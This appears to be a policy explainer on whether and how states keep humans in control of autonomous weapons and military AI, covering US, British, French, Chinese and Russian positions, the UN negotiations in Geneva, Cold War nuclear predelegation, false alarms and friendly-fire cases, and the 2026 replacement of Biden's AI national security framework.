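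The operator chose ten particular tanks, but the drones were not there when the tanks split up, and their software may recognise only a model of tank. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the ten could be anywhere in an area of about 300 square kilometres. Another unit's tanks may be in the same area, including some whose crews are trying to surrender. If the drones attack any tank that matches, they are attacking a type of tank within an area, which the 2023 definition does not allow for a semi-autonomous weapon. The operator's choice would still pick out the same ten tanks if the drones had followed each one since launch.

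Drones searching 300 square kilometres on the basis of old information would struggle to meet the department's test for "fire and forget" missiles. Such missiles qualify as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator selected. A brigade commander could argue that an operator chose those tanks, that the tanks still exist, and that the department lets semi-autonomous weapons find and identify targets by themselves. According to Just Security, the scattering arguably breaks the link to the original human judgement, but the department has not settled the question.

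A swarm that counts as semi-autonomous needs no senior review. If its makers intended it to hunt for scattered tanks in this way, it arguably has an autonomous mode and needs review. If a brigade uses it that way without the makers having intended it, the classification is less clear, although commanders still need approval to use a weapon outside an exemption.

The commander's instructions could solve part of the problem. If the commander limits the attack to two square kilometres and five minutes, the drones must stop or request new input once the tanks have gone, but they would not have to under an order that allows 300 square kilometres and an hour. Either order could be consistent with the directive, so the amount of human judgement in the attack depends heavily on the area and time the commander allows. The White House ordered an update of the directive in 2026, which could make the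 definition clearer.

### Britain, France, China, Russia and Austria

Britain's standard is closer to the American one in practice than its stricter-sounding wording suggests. The Ministry of Defence wants meaningful human control, exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion. The standard in a more recent British military publication is "appropriate human oversight". "Involvement" suggests that a person must do something, whereas the American rule is about what a weapon's design allows. But the ministry accepts that people can be involved either by setting a weapon's limits in advance or by supervising it in real time. It has resisted a fixed minimum because it holds, much as the Americans do, that the right kind of control varies with the weapon and the situation.

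France has said that it will not use fully autonomous lethal weapons, but that it may use partially autonomous ones. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee described a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own rules of operation beyond the framework people had set for it, and act without any assessment by military commanders. The committee objected on moral and practical grounds, including that such a weapon would break the chain of command and that a commander could not be sure it would obey the law of war. A partially autonomous weapon may still choose and attack a target by itself, provided that commanders have set its mission and limits, so the French promise does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack.

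China would ban an even narrower group of weapons. In a 2018 paper it listed five basic features of the weapons it was concerned about:

- They are lethal.
- They act with no human intervention during the whole task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill without regard to conditions or targets.
- They learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect.

Under this definition, an off switch would exempt a weapon from the ban. An army would have little reason to want a weapon with all five features. China has argued that states need to agree on what they are discussing before they regulate it, and that rules should not hold back technology with peaceful uses. These concerns are reasonable, but they do not explain why the definition has to be so narrow. China also said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using such weapons, not on developing them.

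Russia rejected "meaningful human control" as an undefined term in its comments to the UN. At a September 2026 meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with the law of war. But Russia sees no convincing argument for new limits on these weapons, believes the weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Its objection to undefined terms would be stronger if it wanted to define them. Under its approach, each state would decide what control means and whether its own forces had met that standard.

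Austria wants binding law, and at the same meeting its delegate called for a protocol (a treaty added to an existing one) to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Austria argues that the technology is spreading quickly and that a patchwork of national interpretations could weaken the law of war. According to Human Rights Watch, dozens of states on this side of the debate want to ban weapons that work without meaningful human control or that target people, and to regulate the rest. Such a ban would be much broader than China's, because a weapon with an off switch could still be illegal.

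### Principles and declarations

All of these states have agreed on general principles. In 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. They agreed that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because a machine cannot be held accountable. They also agreed that humans and machines can interact in various ways and at various stages of a weapon's life. A state could therefore cite choices that engineers made years before an attack as human involvement.

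The United States' non-binding Political Declaration of 2023 covers all military AI, including decision-support software that the Pentagon's directive leaves out. Governments that endorse it say they will have lawyers review these systems, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, train people to recognise automation bias, and keep the ability to switch systems off. These measures serve some of the same purposes as human approval, but the declaration does not require a person to approve an attack.

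Support for the declarations made at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has fallen. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, roughly 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action. At the second, in South Korea in 2024, the United States endorsed the more detailed Blueprint for Action, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

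Support for action on autonomous weapons has stayed high at the UN General Assembly. The first resolution on the subject passed its committee vote in November 2023 with 164 states in favour, 5 against and 8 abstaining. Russia and India voted against it and China and Israel abstained, according to the United Nations. In 2025 the Assembly adopted another resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, by 164 votes to 6 with 7 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that campaign for a treaty, it called on the CCW states to finish their draft text "with a view to future negotiations" (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). In October 2026 the coalition reported 163 votes in favour of the latest resolution (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

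The majority has therefore barely changed in three years. It can pass resolutions because the General Assembly decides by vote, but it cannot bind the states that disagree. The United States has hardened its position on this kind of resolution. In 2025 it voted against a separate text on military AI that it had supported the year before, saying the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path", as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

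### The talks in Geneva

Only a treaty could turn any of this into an obligation, and the CCW has been the main place to negotiate one. Its 128 parties include the major military powers and decide by consensus, so any party can block an agreement.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025) without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements*, 2025). By August 2026, the number had passed 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

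The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It contains an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, after states had failed for more than a decade to produce one. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, described such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. If the final version kept this idea, it could cover a targeting program that sends orders to a separate drone, but not a program that waits for a person's approval.

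The experts also agreed that control and human judgement are necessary to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law of war. The United States welcomed this passage, even though it had removed the word "control" from parts of its own directive three years earlier. But Italy's delegate said people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". Indirect control could include limits programmed into a weapon long before the attack, so the American, British and French approaches all seem to fit this description.

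Some delegations were unhappy with what the text left out. Austria complained that a few states had forced major deletions and other changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how people should apply judgement and control. France said that limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters were one of the subjects that still needed work. That ability is very close to the feature France uses to define a fully autonomous weapon, so the states had not yet agreed on limits to something France says it would never allow.

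The parties then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, held every five years. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed that the parties start negotiating rules, as reported in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). At the start, Russia objected to the European Union's right to speak, and the conference never formally adopted an agenda.

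The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. According to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency quoted in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), they chose "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. They did not decide whether the instrument will be binding.

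The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, which was limited to elements of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement", although she acknowledged that the secretary-general had hoped for more in 2026. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down". The campaigners' disappointment seems justified, because the states that opposed binding rules gave up very little and can still block the result after taking part for two more years.

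States that want a treaty could negotiate one among themselves, as willing governments did for cluster munitions in 2008 through the Oslo Process. Rauf thinks supporters of binding rules are increasingly prepared to try this if the next two years produce nothing. Such a treaty could contain a real ban, since Russia and the United States could not veto it, but it would not bind them unless they joined. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere because it feared this would deepen the divisions between states.

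### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to reach a much broader agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

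Burnham's main worry was that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The compact would therefore reserve control over AI in general for humans, and none of its four announced subjects is specific to weapons. A promise this general could cover a drone swarm or a targeting program, but it would not by itself specify who must approve an attack or what that person must know.

The G20 includes the United States, Russia, China and India, so Britain will face many of the same governments that disagreed in Geneva. They may find it easier to accept a principle about AI as a whole than a rule about their own weapons. Britain was not one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. In September its delegate had asked only for a new mandate that could "command broad support".

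## What happened to earlier rules that kept weapons decisions with people?

Governments made rules about who may use weapons long before they discussed AI, and enough documents have come out since the Cold War to compare some of those rules with what armed forces did. Some rules kept a decision with a particular person, usually the president, and others kept it with people instead of machines. A general who launches missiles without asking anyone breaks the first kind of rule but not the second.

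### Eisenhower's secret orders

In November 1950 Harry Truman's White House announced that, by law, only the president could authorise the use of the atomic bomb. In 1956 Dwight Eisenhower's administration adopted a secret policy, *NSC 5602/1, "Basic National Security Policy"*. According to Wellerstein (2020), it left nuclear use to the president but allowed him to authorise it in advance.

In late 1956 President Eisenhower authorised air-defence forces in advance to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In late 1959 he approved much broader advance authority for the commanders of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. This chronology comes from *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), which the National Security Archive, a Washington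 research group, compiled from then newly declassified papers.

The commanders could act only if they had no time to consult the president or could not reach anyone entitled to decide, and their authority ended once contact resumed. But the instructions covered major assaults on large American forces abroad, and mostly did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on those forces. Burr (2001) points out that if Soviet-bloc troops had overrun American forces in West Germany in a conventional attack, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Eisenhower knew the instructions were dangerous. He tightened the drafts himself and wanted only six or seven commanders to read them.

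In January 1961 the White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left in place the orders that allowed this, and they still applied during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide to launch. Yet a year later he recommended that Lyndon Johnson renew the orders.

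There was a serious argument for renewing the orders. If nobody could retaliate without the president, a surprise attack on Washington might have prevented any response, which would have made such an attack more tempting. The White House's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968) gives the orders' purpose as "to prevent a breakdown in the chain of command".

At that meeting, in October 1968, Johnson's advisers told him that if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the orders now required commanders to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of which was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) recounts that Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said, "This was dangerous." The next day Johnson approved new orders that allowed a limited response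 against the country responsible and called for a conventional reply to a conventional attack. Until then, commanders had enormous authority but so little discretion that an officer who obeyed would have been carrying out a fixed rule, much as a computer would.

Presidents kept their legal authority throughout, since they approved the orders. But few people who heard the 1950 announcement would have guessed that a general might decide whether to start a nuclear war. The earliest known published reference to the orders appeared in 1983. The government released the text of Eisenhower's instructions in 2001, 42 years after he approved them, and the record of the 1968 meeting in 2012. Some passages are still secret, and the public does not know whether any predelegation continues. In 1998 the White House would not comment on whether any remained, while other sources said that some elements did,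 according to the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

### The Minuteman codes

A coded lock can physically enforce a rule as long as the people at the weapon do not have the code. In 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. McNamara believed the Minuteman missiles, which made up most of the land-based force in the United States, had working locks too.

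*Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reported that earlier rules keeping weapons decisions with people had not held. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, said that the unlock code was eight zeros and that every crew knew it. A decade after the paper appeared, the Air Force told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman.

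Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents, which make his account much more convincing than the denial. In a technical manual from 1973, the code switches are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. "Normal conditions" might mean only peacetime, so the setting alone would not settle the dispute, but a crew that followed the checklist would have launched with the zeros in place. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 also describes a programme to remove the enabling code from the launch centres, so the code must have been there before.

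Even with the code set to zeros, the rules required two qualified people on duty, so one officer could not legally start a war alone. But Blair writes that crews had always broken those rules by sleeping on duty. In 1977 the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews and letting one officer sleep during a shift. To compensate, it installed panels that needed a code sent from outside with the launch order. The missiles thus got a real lock partly because of a staffing cut, and the public learned about the zeros 27 years later. The U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* says that the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now supply the codes.

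### How Perimeter worked

Soviet leaders also feared that an attack on their capital would leave nobody able to order retaliation. Their answer was a system called Perimeter, often known as the Dead Hand, which went on combat duty in 1985 according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Many popular accounts describe it as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a more careful reconstruction:

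1. Satellites or radars report an attack, and the duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call with the country's leaders.
2. The leaders can send a "preliminary command". This switches on the channels that carry launch orders, which do not work in peacetime, and authorises a reserve command post to act under certain conditions. It does not launch anything.
3. If the leaders survive, they normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding whether to fire.
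4. If they do not survive, the reserve post must confirm that nuclear explosions have occurred and that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
5. The crew at the reserve post can then launch special rockets, which transmit the launch order directly to missiles in their silos.

The last part was automatic because the signal bypassed the officers between the reserve post and the missiles, but the crew decided whether to send it. The leaders had delegated that decision to the crew in advance, and the delegation took effect only after the leaders had sent the preliminary command. It is unclear how much choice the crew had once all the conditions were met, since they may have been under orders to fire.

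Soviet designers proposed a version without a crew. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said in a 1993 interview that he and his staff had designed a trigger that used seismic, light and radiation sensors. His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry both approved the design. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it "was never realized" (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*).

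Nine months earlier, Korobushin had told Hines and colleagues that a sensor-triggered system did exist, that nobody needed to push a button, and that it was switched off except in a crisis. A document from 1985 supports Surikov's denial that the trigger existed. In it, a senior party official complained that colleagues had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", as translated in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). He would hardly have complained if the system had already been built. Podvig concludes that the Soviet system never operated in the automatic mode.

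David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet programme, told Daily Kos (2009) that the leadership dropped full automation because it was too risky, and described the crew as a "human firewall". This is one of the clearest cases of a state considering giving a machine the nuclear decision and deciding against it. The officers who made that choice had not promised anyone that they would. They kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter an American attack on Moscow. Most outsiders first heard of it in October 1993, when Blair described it in the New York Times. The Independent reported that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but possible.

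### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warning systems produced so many errors that officers regularly had to deal with them. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about missile displays and another 148 because the displays seemed to show a possible attack, according to The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War*.

On 9 November 1979 software that simulated a Soviet attack somehow reached the live displays at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. Screens showed 1,400 missiles on their way. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. The human check failed at first, because NORAD's officers concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, as the National Security Archive found from later releases. The alert ended because the radars and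 satellites had detected nothing. Notes published in 2020 suggest that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, may have confused two false alarms in the well-known story that he was about to wake President Jimmy Carter that night.

The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty component in a NORAD computer, which put twos into messages that should have contained only zeros. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. NORAD then reported that there was no attack. Its screens had never shown the missiles, because its data came by a different route, and none of the sensors had detected a launch. Engineers modified the software to detect the error if it happened again. The error recurred three days later, but the modified software did not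 detect it at once. Bomber crews started their engines again, and people again had to recognise the mistake.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described this to Carter in a memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). He had less confidence in the computers than before but still trusted the "human safeguards". He worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, and recommended fixing the system "with a minimum of publicity". The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, and argued that the outcome could have been worse if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment or if the two countries had been in a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

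When the satellite warning system gave Petrov a false alarm in September 1983, his crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but they could not see any launches on the visual display. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles than the system had reported, and that the system, which was new, was unreliable.

Podvig thinks the danger has been exaggerated. The original alarm had apparently gone up the whole chain automatically, and higher officers would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. Even if they had believed it, they would probably have done no more than send the preliminary command and wait for explosions. This makes Petrov less of a lone hero, but it strengthens the case for keeping people in warning systems, because several of them could have caught the error. It also shows how much depended on the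 Soviet plan to wait. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data about a missile launch, although Podvig suspects the actual procedures have changed little.

### Air defence and the Vincennes

Air-defence crews have even less time to decide than the officers at NORAD, which is why Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes. But people made the decision to fire on 3 July 1988, when the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board.

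The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off and flew towards it. The crew took it for a fighter, and some of them reported that it was descending to attack. The captain gave the order to fire about seven minutes after take-off. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the Aegis computers had worked properly. Their data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian signal. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led the crew to distort what they saw.

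A person authorised the attack, as the rule required, but the passengers still died. More automation might have saved them or killed them sooner, depending on how engineers had programmed the system to treat an unidentified aircraft. The deaths were public within hours. The following month the Navy published a censored version of its inquiry, which corrected the Pentagon's first claim that the airliner had been descending. The former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

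### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When the US Army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for decades, had helped show that the software could not reliably handle unusual situations. After crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army changed its practice. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley recalls warning of the danger in a 1992 paper, but the Army reduced crew training instead.

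During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado after the system classified it as a missile attacking the unit's radar. Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without realising that this would make the system fire. The system fired an interceptor, which hit a US Navy F-18. The two incidents killed three airmen.

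The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Those procedures suited a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, so crews needed to be far more sceptical of the software. Automation had benefits, because Patriot probably stopped all nine missiles and none did any damage. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements had hit friendly aircraft, and called the rate unacceptable.

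Throughout this period, air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control". According to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the phrase, and in practice it could mean little more than having a "warm body" at the controls. The operators could have stopped the missiles, so they were on the loop, but they had little training in when to doubt the system and almost no time to do so. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automated weapon.

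News of the shootdowns came out almost at once, and the Air Force quickly took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. By July an Army briefing had recommended manual operation, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army later increased oversight and taught crews to question the system, but Hawley thought in 2017 that their training was still too short.

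### Who approves a drone strike

American presidents have repeatedly moved decisions about drone strikes outside conventional war zones between Washington and the field. In 2013 Barack Obama required senior officials to review proposed targets, with the president deciding if they disagreed. Donald Trump's 2017 rules let commanders approve strikes within broad plans for each country. Joe Biden returned approval to the White House in 2021, and in 2025 Trump loosened the rules again.

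The public usually learned of these changes from the press within weeks or months, but got the text only later. The Obama administration published a summary of its rules in 2013 and released the document itself in 2016, after a lawsuit. The changes affected who examined the evidence, how far that person was from the fighting, and whether anyone outside the military had to agree, but none of them gave the decision to a machine.

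### What the successful checks had in common

Delegating to a lower-ranking person carries different risks from delegating to a machine. A commander with predelegated authority might panic or disobey, but could also refuse to act on an order that made no sense. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an automatic alert order to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. According to Podvig, only one obeyed. The rest recognised the order as a mistake, whereas computers all running the same program would probably have obeyed it.

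Most current government promises about human control of nuclear weapons rule out only letting a machine decide to use them. A state could authorize a dozen generals in advance to use nuclear weapons and still truthfully say that humans control the decision. India and Russia are partial exceptions because they name who decides.

The human checks on false alarms worked because officers had separate sources of information, knew that the equipment made mistakes, and could take precautions without doing anything irreversible. Patriot crews had only seconds to decide, poor information from other units, and training that discouraged doubt. The Vincennes crew misread accurate data while under fire, so good information is not enough when people have no time to check their assumptions. After 1977, the Minuteman lock depended less on judgement, because a crew could not launch without the code.

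These cases are a biased sample. Outsiders hear quickly about a shot-down aircraft because it leaves wreckage and bereaved families, and another government often asks questions. The all-zero Minuteman codes hurt nobody, and they might still be secret if a former launch officer had not written about them. American archives also release far more than Russian ones, and China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no comparable public record. Rules have therefore probably failed without an accident more often than the known cases suggest, especially in countries where no one can demand the documents.

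## What has the United States withdrawn or rewritten since 2024?

The United States has changed its rules on AI in national security since 2024, mostly in public. The Biden White House published a list of things agencies must not use AI to do, and the Trump White House revoked it less than 20 months later.

Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024. His White House put the detailed rules in a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. No other state appears to have published such a specific list of rules.

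### Nine prohibited uses

The framework covered "national security systems", roughly the government systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, set separate rules for other federal AI.

Agencies could not use AI with "the intent or purpose" of doing any of nine things. Most of these prohibitions protected individual rights. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. The list also reserved some decisions for humans.

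One of these was the final decision on a person's immigration status, including asylum and entry to the country. The word "final" left room for software to shape the decision. If a program read an asylum claim, scored its credibility at 31 out of 100 and drafted a refusal, and an official signed the draft after two minutes, the agency would arguably have followed the rule, because the official made the final decision. The ban also applied only to national security systems, so ordinary immigration software came under the OMB rules instead.

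The White House rule discussed earlier also came from the list. It barred using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they rigorously tested the system for that use and trained people oversaw the estimates and took responsibility for them. In the invented strike in which software mistook a drilling rig for a rocket launcher, a planning tool also estimated that no civilians were nearby. If the major had served in the US Army, a trained person would have had to take responsibility for that estimate, but this rule would not have required anyone to check whether the rig was a rocket launcher.

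The White House left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, so even the most detailed American list never required a person to approve each strike.

### High-impact uses and waivers

The framework allowed a second group of uses, called "high-impact", if agencies took precautions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to, for example, national security, human rights or safety. Agencies had to presume that certain uses were high-impact, including labelling someone a suspected terrorist and tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military action.

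The framework's examples did not include targeting software, but its general definition seems to cover a program that ranks vehicles or people for attack. The framework partly filled a gap in Directive 3000.09, which does not apply to software that is not part of a weapon system.

Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess its risks and benefits in writing, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators to recognise how it fails. It also had to take steps against automation bias and make clear who was accountable for decisions based on the AI. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The 180-day deadline for starting all this fell in April 2025, three months after Donald Trump returned to office. It is unclear how fully agencies complied.

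An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of these precautions for a particular system for up to a year, and then renew the waiver. The officer had to explain in writing why the precaution would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously obstruct critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The head of the department and the national security adviser had to be told about each waiver within three days, and departments had to publish the number of waivers every year.

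An agency could therefore skip realistic testing of a targeting program during a war, but doing so would leave a record. The waivers did not cover the nine prohibitions. A committee of senior officials at the National Security Council could amend the prohibitions, but no agency could exempt itself from them.

### What replaced the framework

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which rescinds and replaces Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The White House did not name the framework, but Biden's officials had written it to carry out a section of his memorandum, so it almost certainly counts as associated guidance.

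NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial products, ensure that systems are reliable and controllable, and remain accountable for protecting civil liberties. It does not mention nuclear weapons, immigration decisions or casualty estimates. It mentions human oversight only once, where it criticizes America's competitors for neglecting it.

The new memorandum relies on three ideas that could keep people in charge, but each is looser than the rules it replaced:

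- **Chain of command.** The definition is a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. A program is not an individual, so it presumably cannot hold a place in the chain. But a commander who switches on a system in the morning and lets it choose targets all day may still be exercising authority through it.
- **Controllability.** This means the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed", which is closer to a human on the loop than in it. If a drone destroys the wrong truck and its operator then stops it from attacking another, the system may qualify as controllable.
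- **Accountability.** Commanders and agency heads remain responsible at every level for meeting "these obligations". In context, the obligations concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The sentence does not make anyone newly accountable for a mistaken strike, although military law still does.

Trump also ordered three documents within 90 days, by 3 September 2026: a policy on governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and an update of Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the administration has issued any of them.

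The repeal took effect immediately, but the replacements were to come later, which left a gap. Agencies may have kept following their own internal rules in the meantime, since Trump told them to update those rules once the new guidance appeared. The governance policy could bring back part of the old system, because Trump asked for it to be as consistent as appropriate with the OMB's current rules for civilian agencies, which also have a high-impact category.

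### Which prohibitions survive

The table compares the nine prohibitions with the published rules that remain. The classified annex or the new governance policy could restore some of the lapsed prohibitions.

| Use of AI that the framework prohibited | Status | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely for exercising their rights | Mostly survives | The Constitution; NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance |
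| Unlawfully suppressing speech or the right to a lawyer | Survives | The Constitution; NSPM-11 forbids censorship |
| Unlawful discrimination | Survives | Existing law |
| Inferring people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason | Lapsed | No specific rule |
| Inferring religion, ethnicity or similar traits from biometrics alone | Lapsed | No specific rule |
| Estimating casualties without rigorous testing and trained oversight | Partly survives | The law of war; NSPM-11's general demand for testing |
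| Making final immigration decisions | Partly survives | Statutes that give many of these decisions to officials |
| Issuing intelligence reports based only on AI without a warning | Partly survives | General standards for intelligence analysis |
| Removing a human from nuclear decisions | Partly survives | Section 1638; the May 2026 national report |

The repeal made little difference to the prohibitions on conduct that is unlawful anyway, but it mattered more where Biden's officials had gone further than the law.

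The rule on casualty estimates was the only one of the nine that dealt directly with conventional strikes. The law of war still requires commanders to take precautions to protect civilians, and the armed forces have their own procedures for estimating collateral damage. But no published presidential rule now requires a trained person to take responsibility for an estimate that software produced. NSPM-11 calls for "rigorous" testing of AI in general, so the requirement for human oversight has weakened more than the requirement for testing.

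Immigration decisions are better protected because Congress has given deportation hearings to immigration judges, whom the law defines as attorneys, so an agency cannot simply appoint a program. Like the framework's former ban, however, these statutes do not prevent a judge or an officer from relying heavily on a program's recommendation.

The nuclear rule lost the most force. Section 1638 is a statute, but it covers only the execution of a president's decision. The promise to keep a human in the loop for "informing" decisions now rests mainly on the national report the United States submitted in May 2026. A month later, Trump revoked the rule that had turned this promise into an instruction to agencies. The administration may consider the report sufficient, but officials who automate part of the warning system no longer risk violating a published White House prohibition.

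The framework had also instructed agencies to follow the non-binding Political Declaration on military AI, which gave the declaration some force within the American government. NSPM-11 removed that instruction but did not withdraw the declaration.

### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

Trump ordered a new Directive 3000.09 in a single sentence. The secretary must make sure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", keep the directive consistent with the rest of NSPM-11, and review it every year. Trump did not say whether the secretary should keep the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

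The law firm Crowell & Moring told its clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare (Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026)). It could, because the secretary could drop the senior review of autonomous weapons without asking Congress, but the change could also be smaller. The 2023 update kept the central rule and mostly changed exemptions and definitions, and Just Security argued in July 2026 for updating the definitions again instead of starting over.

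An annual review makes sense for a policy on fast-moving technology, since more than ten years passed between its first and second versions. It also gives officials a yearly chance to loosen the rules slightly. A series of small changes would attract less attention than one large change, even though the secretary must notify Congress's defence committees of each one. Congress has also taken an interest in exceptions to the directive. LawAI, an AI and law research group, lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable parts of the defence act for 2026.

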